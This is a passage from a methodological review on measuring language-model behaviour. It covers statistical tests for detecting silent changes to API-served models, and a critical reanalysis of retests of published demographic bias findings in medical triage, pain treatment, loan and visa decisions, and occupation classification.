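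The unique fraction doesn't show how often two runs differ, although the study concludes from the first row that GPT-4o mini gave different outputs about a quarter of the time at temperature 0. If 30 runs produce seven different texts, the fraction is 0.23. Two of those runs would differ 37% of the time if 24 runs gave the same text and the other six each gave a unique one, but 89% of the time if the seven texts were about equally common.

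These figures don't show whether either model changed between dates, because the study didn't compare dates. The measure would also be of little use for detecting a change at temperature 0.7, because almost every text is already unique and even a completely different model could hardly raise the fraction. The Llama results are hard to reconcile with the fixed random seeds that Nicholson describes, since a local model run with the same seed should largely produce the same text. Nicholson also calls this model Llama 3.1 in some places and Llama 3 in another.

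### Testing whether two endpoints serve the same model

For long answers, an evaluator can use a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of outputs could come from the same distribution. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed one for comparing a provider's model with a reference, which can be a trusted copy of the model or the same endpoint at an earlier date. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

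$$\mathrm{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)]$$

Here $y$ and $y'$ are two answers from the first source to a prompt, $z$ and $z'$ are two answers from the second source to the same prompt, and $k$ measures how similar two answers are. The result, averaged over prompts, is positive when answers from the same source resemble each other more than answers from different sources. If $k$ is 1 for identical answers and 0 for all others, the MMD is twice the amount by which the flip rate exceeds the average floor, or 0.10 in the example with 400 prompts.

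Identical long answers are rare, so Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two texts have the same token. The evaluator can get a p-value by shuffling the answers between the two sources, as in the permutation tests for targeted edits. Rauba and colleagues designed their test, which compares whole answers, to detect changes in models as well as prompts. Both tests assume that answers from the two sources are interchangeable if nothing has changed, so unusual server load on one day could also produce a significant result.

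In simulations, Gao and colleagues had models continue 25 Wikipedia passages ten times each. Their test had a median power of 77.4% to detect models with compressed weights or watermarked output. They then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models in summer 2024 and found that 11 differed from Meta's published weights. The paper discloses that Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test.

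*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports much lower power. Against compressed versions of smaller models, the test's power stayed below 20% and was usually close to the 5% expected by chance. The MMD could also be large between two copies of the same model, even with a reputable provider, probably because their serving software differed. A large MMD is therefore weak evidence that a provider has substituted another model. This matters less to an evaluator comparing results from different dates, since a change in serving software can also alter those results.

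When the weights are public, the evaluator can run a reference copy locally. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test that takes one answer per prompt from the provider and typically 100 from the local copy. It then ranks the provider's answer among the local ones. If both models are the same, every rank is equally likely.

### Cheaper early warnings

Monitoring an endpoint every hour requires a cheaper test. The method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token of output, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These values fluctuate slightly even when the model stays the same. The method therefore collects two sets of requests, averages each token's log probability within each set, and measures how far the averages differ. A permutation test then judges whether the difference is larger than chance would explain.

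The researchers tested log-probability tracking on 290 slightly altered versions of five open models. They measured performance by the probability that a method gives an altered model a higher score than an unaltered one, where 50% is no better than guessing. This probability was 91.5% for log-probability tracking, 67.0% for the MMD test and 87.8% for a test with 100 algebra questions. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 with log-probability tracking, $146 with the MMD test and $332 with the algebra test. However, only 23% of the endpoints they reached through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities.

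Chauvin and colleagues developed a method that needs only the output text. It looks for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied for most likely, because a tiny change in the model can break the tie. The software sends random one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that produce different outputs. It found such prompts for 78% of 131 endpoints. In an earlier trial, the researchers checked 53 endpoints every day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, a redirect of requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different 14-billion-parameter model.

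Both methods can detect changes far too small to affect an evaluation, including a single step of additional training, so an alarm is a reason to rerun the anchor prompts and check whether the change matters for the cases under study.

### Watching a longer series

Frequent testing produces false alarms. An evaluator who tests every day at the 5% level will get about 18 a year from a model that never changes, and has a 79% chance of at least one in the first 30 days.

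A control chart uses a stricter limit, often three standard deviations from the expected value. With the 400 anchor prompts, the evaluator would investigate only on days with 39 or more flips, and false alarms would occur roughly once every one to two years. The daily runs need to be compared with several reference runs, because if there were only one and it was unusual, it would distort every point on the chart.

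This limit is slow to detect small changes. If an update raises the expected number of flips from 24 to 30, the chart takes about 18 days on average to signal it. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* suggests for future work, adds up small excesses:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - 27)$$

Here $x_t$ is the number of flips on day $t$, and 27 is halfway between 24 and 30. On a normal day the sum tends to fall back towards zero. After the update it rises by three a day on average, so an alarm limit of 24 would detect the change in eight or nine days. It would also raise fewer false alarms than the three-standard-deviation limit.

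Once the series is complete, a change-point test can estimate when the change happened. It compares the averages before and after every possible date and selects the date with the largest difference relative to chance variation. Trying many dates makes a large difference more likely to appear by chance, so the evaluator should shuffle the days many times and repeat the whole search each time to get a valid p-value.

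Real monitoring systems use strict rules for the same reason. The log-probability study covered 42.8 years of combined observation, and hourly tests at the 5% level would have produced nearly 19,000 false alarms. It flagged a change only when the difference between one day's requests and the next was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and exceeded a fixed minimum. Chauvin and colleagues took only three samples per prompt each day. If two tokens are equally likely, all three samples match one time in four, which can make it look as if the tokens are no longer equally likely. They therefore averaged over up to five prompts and counted a change only if it lasted at least four days.

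#### Does performance follow a weekly cycle?

Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave a date-stamped version of GPT-4o the same physics question ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. They found no upward or downward trend in its scores, but reported daily and weekly cycles that accounted for about 20% of the variance in the ten-run averages. They suggested server load as a possible cause.

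The evidence for these cycles is weak. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.260, so averages of ten independent runs should have a variance of 0.260²/10, or about 0.0068. The published figures imply an observed variance of about 0.0069, so independent variation between runs could account for nearly all of it. Tschisgale and Wulff also tested almost 90 frequencies at the 5% level without correcting for multiple tests. They found six significant frequencies, when about four would be expected by chance.

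*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* tracked the same version of GPT-4o from June to December 2025 and flagged no change, although its day-to-day comparison would have missed a cycle within each day. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) ran a task with GPT-4.1 on five days, including a weekend. Responses came faster at the weekend, but average performance was fairly stable. Tschisgale and Wulff recommend spreading runs evenly over a full week, which requires no extra calls and would prevent bias from any weekly cycle.

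## What happened when published bias findings were retested

Yang and colleagues used their paraphrase baseline to retest four published datasets for demographic bias. They found that gender clearly affected how models guessed people's occupations. In medical triage, pain treatment and decisions such as loans and visas, few effects of gender, race or age could be distinguished from the baseline. None of the retests repeated the original study exactly, which limits how far the negative results apply to the original findings.

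### Gender and writing style in medical triage

Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, asked four models and 36 medical students whether patients could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed tests and other resources. They edited the patient descriptions by swapping or removing gender markers or by adding uncertain or expressive language. They used mutual information to compare the answers before and after each edit and concluded that the edits influence models more than clinicians.

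Part of this gap could come from the measure, because mutual information is low when nearly all answers are the same. The models almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended tests or other resources. If a model answers yes for 99% of patients and never changes an answer, its mutual information is only 0.08 bits, compared with 1 bit for an equally consistent model that answers yes for half of them. Disagreement between students also lowered the clinicians' score, because no student saw two versions of the same patient.

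Yang and colleagues retested the 100 descriptions that had gender and style edits. They used the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, whereas the original study used GPT-4, a medical model called Palmyra-Med, and Llama 3 in the same two sizes. They didn't test clinicians, so the claim that models are more sensitive than clinicians remains untested against a baseline.

Combining four edits, three questions, two models and five measures gave 120 tests, of which five were significant after correction. All five involved the expressive-language edit and the 8B model. The flip rate, JSD and KL divergence exceeded the baseline for the question about managing at home, as did JSD and KL divergence for the question about needing a visit. Because the five measures describe the same answers, a fairer count is two effects among 24 combinations of edit, question and model.

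None of the 60 tests of gender edits was significant. On every question, the gender swap changed the answer for at most one more patient than the paraphrase did. The gender edits also didn't exceed the fixed-sentence baseline, so the null result doesn't depend only on the quality of the paraphrases.

The null result for uncertain language is less convincing. The uncertain-language edit changes so much of the text that a paraphrase of similar size can easily alter the meaning. In the 70B model, the paraphrases flipped answers about visits ten percentage points more often than the uncertain language did. Hedging may have little effect on the model, or some paraphrases may have changed the medical content.

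#### Two noise floors on the same patients

Of the 14 MedPerturb combinations that exceeded the rerun floor, 12 didn't exceed the paraphrase floor. Those 12 included all six combinations for uncertain language, four for expressive language and two for swapping gender in the 70B model. Yang and colleagues conclude that using only a rerun floor would greatly overcount effects of the targeted factor.

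The two tests differ in more than their baseline. The rerun test used the frequencies of ten sampled answers, while the paraphrase test used token probabilities or a majority vote of three answers. A positive result was also easier to get in the rerun test, which only required the answers to the edited prompt to be distinguishable from the answers to the original, whereas the paraphrase test required one change to be larger than another. Yang and colleagues don't separate the effects of these differences. Sampling ten answers to every paraphrase and checking each paraphrase's JSD against the edit's would have allowed a direct comparison.

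The two gender results for the 70B model still matter to patients because its answers about managing at home and about tests changed with the patient's gender by more than chance would explain.

### Race and gender in pain treatment

*Q-Pain* (Logé, Dadey and colleagues, 2021) contains 50 descriptions of patients who should receive pain medication. The study varied the patient's race, gender and first name and measured how likely GPT-2 Large and GPT-3 were to refuse treatment. GPT-3's average probability of refusal was 26.6% for Black women and 24.8% for White men. The probability was below 50% for every patient, so at temperature 0 GPT-3 would have chosen treatment every time. The differences in GPT-2 Large mostly disadvantaged Asian men.

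Logé and colleagues compared eight groups, formed from four races and two genders, in 28 pairs. After correction, they found 12 conclusive differences for GPT-3 and seven for GPT-2 Large. Yang and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 experiment and found five, with Asian men again faring worst. The largest gap was 2.9 percentage points, between Asian and Hispanic men.

For each pair of groups, Yang and colleagues also paraphrased one group's descriptions, changing about as many tokens as differed between the two groups' descriptions. In four of the five pairs with significant gaps, paraphrasing also changed the probability of refusal significantly. They take this as a reason to doubt that race caused the gaps.

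#### Why two significant results don't make two equal effects

A significant result indicates that an effect is unlikely to be zero, and two effects can both be significant even if one is much larger. Suppose a model refuses Asian men 2.5 percentage points more often than Black men, with a standard error of 0.6, and a paraphrase raises the refusal rate by 1.0 point, with a standard error of 0.2. Both results are highly significant, but the gap between the groups is 1.5 points larger than the paraphrase's effect. If the errors are independent, that difference is about 2.4 standard errors from zero. If the paraphrase had lowered the refusal rate, it couldn't account for any of the gap.

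Yang and colleagues report how many paraphrase effects were significant but not their sizes or directions, so the count of four out of five can't settle the question. In a second analysis, they compared the groups with the baselines directly, using a regression to estimate how the log-odds of treatment changed when they changed White men to Asian or Black men.

| GPT-2 Large, change in log-odds of treatment | Compared with paraphrased prompts about White men | Compared with prompts about White men plus a fixed sentence |
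|---|---|---|
| Asian men | −0.004 (p = 0.427) | −0.087 (p < 0.001) |
| Black men | +0.117 (p = 0.999) | +0.034 (p = 0.819) |

The disadvantage for Asian men disappears when the comparison uses paraphrases. But the estimate for Black men rises by the same amount, 0.083, which suggests that paraphrasing made GPT-2 less likely to recommend treatment for White men. The gap for Asian men is therefore no larger than the effect of a rewording, though GPT-2 might still answer differently for an Asian man and a White man with identically worded descriptions. The same shift explains the p-value of 0.999 for Black men, because the test only looked for worse treatment of non-White patients. A test in the other direction would have found a significant advantage for Black men.

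This direct comparison covered only Asian and Black men against White men. None of the five significant gaps in the repeated experiment involved those pairs, so the comparison did not test the largest differences.

Unfamiliar names are another possible explanation. Both GPT-2 and GPT-3 sometimes replaced the patient's name with "Patient C", mostly when the name was Asian, so they may have handled those names poorly. A control with equally rare names or words could help separate the effect of unfamiliar names from the effect of race. For future work, Logé and colleagues suggested a neutral baseline that either states no race or gender or uses an irrelevant descriptor such as "green" or "short".

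#### Newer models on the same cases

The regression showed no disadvantage for Asian or Black men in Qwen3 with 8 or 32 billion parameters. *Bias patterns in the application of LLMs for clinical decision support* (Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti, 2024) also used Q-Pain and, according to Yang and colleagues, found no significant overall bias in eight newer models. However, its sample prompt calls the patient "Patient D" instead of using a name, which omits one of the original signals of race and gender.

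*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* describes a larger test of 24 configurations of 17 models on the Q-Pain cases and six others. None of its 1,386 comparisons between patient groups remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In 237 of 238 Q-Pain comparisons of pain ratings, equivalence tests put the difference within a quarter of a point on a scale from 0 to 10, so current models seem to rate pain almost equally across groups on these cases. The evidence about opioid prescribing is weaker because the bounds on those differences are less precise.

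### Loans, visas and other decisions

Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, tested Claude 2.0 on 70 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan or grant a visa, where a yes always benefited the person. Compared with a 60-year-old white man, Claude favoured women, non-binary people and people of other races, and disfavoured people over 60. The researchers published the scenarios as the DiscrimEval dataset.

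Yang and colleagues ran the scenarios on the two Llama 3.1 models, comparing one reference person with 14 others who differed in gender, race or age. In the 70B model, changing the person from white to Black raised the log-odds of a yes by 1.00 on average, which would turn a probability of 50% into 73%. Changing the age from 60 to 100 lowered the log-odds by 0.72. But none of the 14 contrasts significantly exceeded the paraphrase baseline in either model.

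#### Size without direction

All five measures in this retest were unsigned, meaning they captured the size of a change but not its direction. Suppose describing a person as Black raises the log-odds of a yes by 1 in all 70 scenarios, while paraphrasing raises them by 1 in 35 scenarios and lowers them by 1 in the other 35. If yes and no start out equally likely, the two changes produce the same JSD. An unsigned test would find no difference between them, even though describing the person as Black always helps and paraphrasing has no effect on average.

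The direction can be even harder to see if the model already favours yes. If the probability of yes starts at 95%, raising the log-odds by 1 takes it to 98%, while lowering them by 1 takes it to 87%. A consistent benefit would therefore produce a smaller JSD than paraphrases that shift the probability in both directions.

The published p-values are consistent with this concern. In the 70B model, the contrast closest to significance was between people aged 20 and 60 (p = 0.007), although the average shift was only 0.06. The contrast between Black and white people had a larger average shift, 1.00, but its smallest p-value was 0.032.

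Yang and colleagues didn't apply their regression here because each contrast compares one category with a fixed reference. But they recorded the log-odds for the reference, the changed person and the paraphrase in every scenario, so they could have tested the direction with a paired t-test on the difference between the changed person and the paraphrase. They report the average shift for each contrast but not for the paraphrases, so readers can't do this calculation from the published tables.

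Before correction for multiple tests, seven of the 14 contrasts in the 70B model had a p-value below 0.05 on at least one measure. If the measures were independent, chance would produce about three. The contrasts share reference prompts, so they aren't independent of each other. The seven results are a reason to test more scenarios, but they don't establish an effect.

#### The original evidence about wording

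Tamkin and colleagues had already checked whether their results depended on how they wrote the scenarios. They rewrote the scenarios in six ways, including bulleted lists, emotional language and sloppy text with typos, and varied the person's identity within each version. The size of the effects changed, but their direction stayed broadly the same. This is good evidence that the pattern in Claude 2.0 didn't come from one particular wording. Yang and colleagues also say their Llama results don't contradict the original Claude results.

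The rewrites don't test the identity words themselves. *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs* (Kohankhaki et al., 2026) suggests that some measured bias comes from markedness, the habit of mentioning a characteristic only when it seems unusual. Writers often specify "Black president" but rarely "White president". A prompt that states "white" may therefore be unusual input for a model, which could affect every racial contrast in DiscrimEval. When Tamkin and colleagues used names instead of stating race and gender, the effects became much smaller, although they remained significant for every group except Black people. The decrease is consistent with an effect of the explicit labels, but it could also have occurred because names signal race less clearly.

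### A gender effect that exceeded the baseline

The Bias in Bios dataset contains online biographies labelled by gender and occupation. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) used it to study how well classifiers identified people's occupations. The share of people classified correctly differed by gender, and these differences followed existing gender imbalances in the occupations.

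For a new experiment, Yang and colleagues selected 4,472 of the biographies, with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses, and asked the two Qwen3 models to choose between "professor" and "nurse". Changing a person's gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by 0.52 in the 8B model and 0.49 in the 32B model. Both effects were highly significant against the paraphrases and against a fixed sentence.

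The 32B model's flip rate after the gender swap was only 0.7 percentage points above the paraphrase floor. The models usually gave one answer a much higher probability than the other, and the standard deviation of their log-odds was about 15 to 20. If the log-odds were normally distributed around zero, a shift of 0.5 would change the answer for only about 1% of people. The same shift would change more answers if the log-odds were closer to zero.

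The effect had the same direction in a separate set of 1,724 biographies. In the 8B model, the log-odds fell by 0.55, but the excess in the flip rate was no longer significant (p = 0.093). The experiment shows that a bias in the expected direction can remain after comparison with paraphrases. It doesn't retest the original finding about classifiers, because it didn't measure how often the models identified men and women correctly.

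### What the negative results could have missed

| Dataset | Models in the original study | Models in the retest | Cases | Direction tested against paraphrases? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedPerturb | GPT-4, Llama 3 (8B and 70B), Palmyra-Med | Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) | 100 | No |
| Q-Pain | GPT-2 Large, GPT-3 | GPT-2 Large, Qwen3 (8B and 32B) | 50 | Only for Asian and Black men against White men |
| DiscrimEval | Claude 2.0 | Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) | 70 | No |
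| Bias in Bios | Occupation classifiers | Qwen3 (8B and 32B) | 4,472 and 1,724 | Yes |

The biography results can help us judge the smaller retests. With 4,472 biographies, the increase in the 32B model's JSD was almost eight standard errors (p ≈ 10⁻¹⁵). With 100 biographies, the same increase would be 1.2 standard errors (p ≈ 0.12), and the excess flips would amount to less than one biography. The signed regression result would still be about three standard errors, because its p-value on the full set was below 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

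With a dataset the size of MedPerturb, the unsigned tests would therefore probably have missed the gender bias that the regression found. MedPerturb records each patient's original gender, so researchers could run the same signed regression on its gender swaps.

The strict correction makes small effects harder to detect. For the test to keep 80% power, an effect has to be about 40% larger at the corrected MedPerturb threshold than at 0.05. If the paraphrases flip 10% of 100 answers, and the edit's flips are independent of theirs, the edit would have to flip nearly 30% for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Fewer flips would be enough if the same patients' answers tend to flip under both, but the test would still usually miss a difference of a few percentage points.

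The choice of models and the answer format also limit the conclusions. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 and Meta released Llama 3.1 in 2024, so most of the negative results concern models well behind those in use in 2026. All four retests asked for a yes-or-no answer or a choice between two options. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports that forced-choice benchmarks miss biases that appear only in open-ended responses. A model that makes the same yes-or-no decision for men and women could still give them different advice.

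These objections don't validate the original claims about MedPerturb and Q-Pain, because the original studies didn't control for rewording. Yang and colleagues interpret their null results only as a failure to distinguish the effects from those of paraphrasing. None of the four original teams appears to have published a reply.

### Recent audits with other controls

Some recent audits have found differences between groups after checking for instability or testing whether outputs shifted more in one direction. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) first reran the same cases and excluded MedGemma-4B-PT, a medical model whose predictions were exactly consistent in only 3.7% of cases. In the larger MedGemma-27B-IT, changing demographic details lowered the urgency rating in 31% of comparisons and raised it in 9%. A fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter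 Qwen2.5 model changed its rating in fewer than 5%.

Rerun noise should move ratings up about as often as down, so it can't easily explain the imbalance in MedGemma-27B-IT. Rewording could still shift ratings in one direction, and a rerun check doesn't rule that out. The imbalance is stronger evidence than a high flip rate alone, but showing that the demographic details caused it would require a paraphrase comparison.

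*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) compared decisions with and without information about race and gender. Removing this information changed GPT-4.1's log-odds by an average of 3.85 in either direction, and Qwen2.5-7B's by 1.34. These averages are hard to interpret without a noise floor. The study also found that both models consistently favoured particular groups (p < 0.001 for both). General sensitivity to rewording does not easily explain a consistent preference, although the words used for each group could have their own effects.

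An earlier study of charitable aid found that models rated requests from people with Black names 0.090 points higher on average. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) gave five current models job applications, loan applications and medical cases that were identical except for the name. None of the 36 planned contrasts was significant after correction. In hiring, Black names had an advantage of 0.047 points, with a 95% interval of 0.002 to 0.092. An equivalence test ruled out an advantage as large as the one in the earlier study, but an advantage about half that size remains plausible.

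They also planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings to check whether their analysis recovered them. It estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, but the interval for the smaller one included zero, so the test couldn't reliably detect a disparity that small. Adding a consistent shift to the MedPerturb and DiscrimEval answers in the same way would show how large a bias the retests by Yang and colleagues could have missed.

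## Why groups remain hard to compare

Even with a sound baseline, an evaluator can't simply rank models by their bias or say which group a model treats worst. Noise can differ between models and between groups, and the words that signal a group can affect a model's output for reasons unrelated to the group.

### Models with different floors

When Yang and colleagues compared the MedPerturb gender swap with reruns, the two Llama models had almost the same JSD on the question about managing at home, but only the less noisy 70B model's result was significant. This doesn't establish a difference between the models, which would take a direct test of whether one model's JSD exceeds its noise floor by more than the other's.

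Flip rates can be even more misleading. Suppose an edit raises the probability of "yes" by ten percentage points in two models. One model is undecided on most cases, and the other usually answers no.

| | Undecided model | Decided model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes" before and after | 0.50, 0.60 | 0.05, 0.15 |
| Average rerun floor | 49% | 17.5% |
| Expected flip rate | 50% | 18.5% |
| Shift in log-odds | 0.41 | 1.21 |
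| Signed result with 200 cases | 2.0 standard errors | 3.3 standard errors |

The undecided model looks almost three times as biased as the decided one by flip rate, but a third as biased by log-odds. The edit produces ten more yes answers per 100 cases in both models. Evaluators comparing models should therefore choose the unit in advance, and the shift in probability is usually the easiest to relate to the people affected. Each model's shift needs its own confidence interval, and the undecided model would have to answer 2.8 times as many cases as the decided one for the intervals to be equally narrow.

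### Groups with different floors

A model can also be less consistent with one group than with another. In the following invented example, half the patients need admission and half don't.

| | Male version | Female version |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of admission for patients who need it | 95% | 80% |
| Chance of admission for patients who don't | 5% | 20% |
| Overall admission rate | 50% | 50% |
| Rerun floor | 9.5% | 32% |

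The model admits equal numbers of men and women, so a signed test on all the cases would detect no difference. But it sends home one in five women who need admission, compared with one in 20 men. It also admits four times as many women as men who could have stayed at home. The inconsistency is itself a harm, because a woman's care depends more on chance than a man's.

To find such a difference, the evaluator has to run both versions of each case several times. The evaluator then subtracts one version's noise floor from the other's for each case and bootstraps over cases to get an interval for the average difference. If the cases have correct answers, the evaluator should also run separate signed tests on the patients who need admission and those who don't.

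A higher floor for a group doesn't always mean the model is less reliable for that group. If a model admits each man with probability 10% and each woman with probability 30%, the floors are 18% and 42%, but the main finding is the difference in admission rates. Evaluators should therefore report the floors and the rates together.

Direct evidence about how often noise floors differ between groups is scarce. Bellibatlu and colleagues measured the floor only under their reference description, so their results don't show whether the clinical agent was equally consistent for other patients. Their ten runs of sixteen vignettes took 800 model calls, and measuring the floor for each additional group would take another 800.

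### Cues that differ as text

Evaluators can signal a group with a label, a name or a style of writing, but each of these also changes something else in the prompt.

| Cue | What else it changes | Possible control |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit label, such as "white" | How usual the phrase is | The same text without a label, and with an irrelevant label |
| First name | The name's familiarity, and hints about age or class | Another name from the same group |
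| Dialect or style | Grammar, vocabulary, spelling and length | An equally heavy rewrite in the original style |

#### Labels in template probes

A template probe is a fixed sentence with a gap for a group label, such as "It was a splendid show of ___ heritage." Kohankhaki et al. trained ten models to classify the sentiment of text as negative, neutral or positive, then filled such templates with labels for six racial and ethnic groups. For each group, they measured how often a model misclassified a positive or neutral sentence as negative, and compared that rate with the average across the groups.

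On one of the template sets, most models made this mistake significantly more often when the label was "White". The same tendency appeared with two other sets of templates, and when the researchers prompted models instead of training them for the task. Kohankhaki et al. suspect that the cause is markedness, since writers seldom state that someone is white. Taken at face value, the results would instead mean that language models are biased against White people.

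They present this explanation as a hypothesis. An evaluator could test it by comparing "a White cartoonist" and "a Black cartoonist" with plain "a cartoonist" and with a rare-token control such as "a left-handed cartoonist".

#### Names

*EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency triage, changes a patient's gender and first name together in its main edit and separately in others. A gender-only edit turns "Keisha, 59-year-old female" into "Keisha, 59-year-old male", and a name-only edit replaces "Keisha" with "Aaliyah", another name from the audit's list for Black women.

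The name-only edit is a useful control because it changes the name but not the group. If it changes as many triage ratings as the main edit does, there is no evidence of an effect specific to gender. The gender-only edit is harder to interpret because a man called Keisha is unusual, and the mismatch itself may affect the ratings. The audit also runs 500 cases twice at temperature 0 to measure a rerun floor.

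#### Styles and dialects

In *Exploring Robustness of LLMs to Paraphrasing Based on Sociodemographic Factors*, Arora, Karimi and Flek (2025) had Llama 2 rewrite 1,954 questions about social situations in the supposed styles of different ages and genders. Llama 2 and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model then answered them.

| Version of the questions | Llama 2 accuracy | Mistral accuracy |
|---|---|---|
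| Original | 57.9% | 66.4% |
| Male style | 57.6% | 64.3% |
| Female style | 56.8% | 63.8% |
| Under 20 | 54.6% | 64.0% |
| 20 to 60 | 57.7% | 65.5% |
| Over 60 | 56.8% | 65.5% |

The largest gap between two age styles is 3.1 percentage points, for Llama 2. With this many questions, the standard error of a difference between two separate sets would be about 1.6 points, and pairing would probably make it smaller. So the gap may be real, but its cause is unclear. Under GPT-2, an older model used as an outside check, the under-20 style was much less predictable than the 20-to-60 style, with a perplexity of 125 against 79. The models may have done worse on unusual text in general rather than on young people's language in particular.

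The rewrites are also Llama 2's imitations of how each group writes. In a sample of paired rewrites, a separate word-based tool rated the "female" version as more female than the "male" version in only 72% of pairs. A better test would use text by real members of each group, along with neutral rewrites of equal length and unpredictability. The two models date from 2023, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence about current models.

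In *PARSE*, Lacalamita (2026) rewrote requests for film recommendations and questions about whether it is appropriate to share certain information. Changing single grammatical features had minimal effects on GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.2 and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Typos and dialect rewrites had significant effects, moving recommendations towards more generic, higher-rated films and making the privacy judgments more restrictive. The effects grew with the intensity of the rewrite, so a comparison between two dialects could partly measure how far each is from standard English.

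Whether to subtract that distance depends on the claim, as it does with one-word edits. A rerun floor is enough to show that people who write in a dialect get different answers. To claim that the model reacts to the dialect itself, the evaluator also needs to compare against an equally heavy rewrite in standard English.

### Why a null result for a label doesn't cover other cues

A model can receive information about a patient's race from more than an explicit label. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that real medical records also signal a patient's background through names, postcodes and the way clinicians write. They cite earlier work showing that race remains detectable in clinical notes after redaction. If an audit finds that changing "Black" to "white" has no effect, that result does not show that the model ignores race.

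The other cues can even cause the null result. If a patient's name is Keisha and the notes describe her neighbourhood, the model may already respond to those details, so a line stating her race may add little. Swapping only that line would then leave the answer almost unchanged, although the model treats her differently from a patient with another name and address.

Training can also affect a model's responses to different cues in different ways. Lacalamita cites a study in which alignment, the training that adjusts a model to people's preferences, improved performance on a dialogue task but widened the gap between varieties of English from about 1% to as much as 17.1%. A model could learn to ignore stated identities while becoming worse at handling the language that some groups use.

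Explicit labels are still worth testing because they are easy to control. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues, 2026) put statements such as "I am a younger male immigrant professional" before 30 requests for career advice. GPT-4 used significantly more cautious language, such as "might" and "could", with younger men. The study collected one answer per combination of request and identity, which is enough for a paired test of direction but not for estimating a rerun floor. The result also doesn't show how GPT-4 responds to someone whose age or nationality is apparent only from their writing.

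The remedy is to test each cue separately, with its own control, and to name the cue in the conclusion. "Changing the stated race had no detectable effect" is a much narrower claim than "the model is not racially biased".

#### The task can change the verdict

A cue may also matter in one task but not in another. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model write about Christian and Muslim men and women in four formats. They varied the occupation, wording, decoding settings and random seed to produce 3,200 outputs, then counted those with stereotype keywords. For every group, these keywords appeared in more than 5% of story continuations but less than 5% of memos from a human resources department.

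An evaluator who flags rates above 5% would therefore reach opposite verdicts from the two formats. Neither verdict would show whether the model treats groups unequally, because a model can use stereotypes equally often for all of them. When Vladimirova and colleagues combined the formats, the largest gap between groups on any of their measures was about six percentage points. An audit should use the tasks that the deployed system performs and report the rates and gaps for each one.

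### Comparing cultural values

Researchers also give models survey questions written for people and infer which countries' values the answers resemble. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) asked twelve models ten such questions, on subjects including religion, trust and abortion. They placed the results on the Inglehart-Welzel map, which arranges countries along two axes, one from survival to self-expression values and the other from traditional to secular values.

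For each model and question, they calculated the ratio

$$\mathrm{NSR} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}+\sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}$$

Seed noise, $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$, is the standard deviation of ten answers to the same prompt. Prompt noise, $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$, is the standard deviation across 30 introductory instructions, which combined three tones with ten descriptions of the respondent. The ratio's denominator, $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$, is the standard deviation of the models' average answers to the question. A ratio above 1 means the two kinds of noise add up to more than the spread between models.

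The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of 117 model-question combinations (42%). It exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions for GPT-4o but on only two for GPT-4o mini, so larger models weren't necessarily more stable. Changing the tone alone moved Mistral 7B by 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between some countries, but moved a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model by only 0.1.

The broad finding of earlier research still held. With a neutral tone, all ten models that answered enough questions landed in the self-expression half of the map, where Western countries tend to be. But the noise undermines any precise claim about which country a model resembles.

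The threshold of 1 is strict because the ratio adds seed noise and prompt noise, while independent sources of noise combine to less than their sum. If each is 0.6 and the spread between models is 1, the ratio is 1.2, but the combined noise is only 0.85, and averaging over 30 prompts would reduce it to about 0.15. The ratio therefore describes a single answer better than a model's average position. The threshold is too lenient for Claude Sonnet 4.6, because Nguyen and Ahmad couldn't vary its seed and recorded no seed noise for it. They treat its ratios as lower bounds. They also ran the open models at temperature 1 to measure seed noise and temperature 0 to measure prompt noise, so the sum doesn't describe either setting.

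Comparing models prompt by prompt would remove some of the noise, because any movement that two models share cancels out of the difference between them. A combative tone, for example, moved the models' positions by an average of 0.51 units towards secular values. Nguyen and Ahmad recommend choosing the instructions in advance, reporting at least one alternative, and drawing a confidence region around each position.

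#### Refusals

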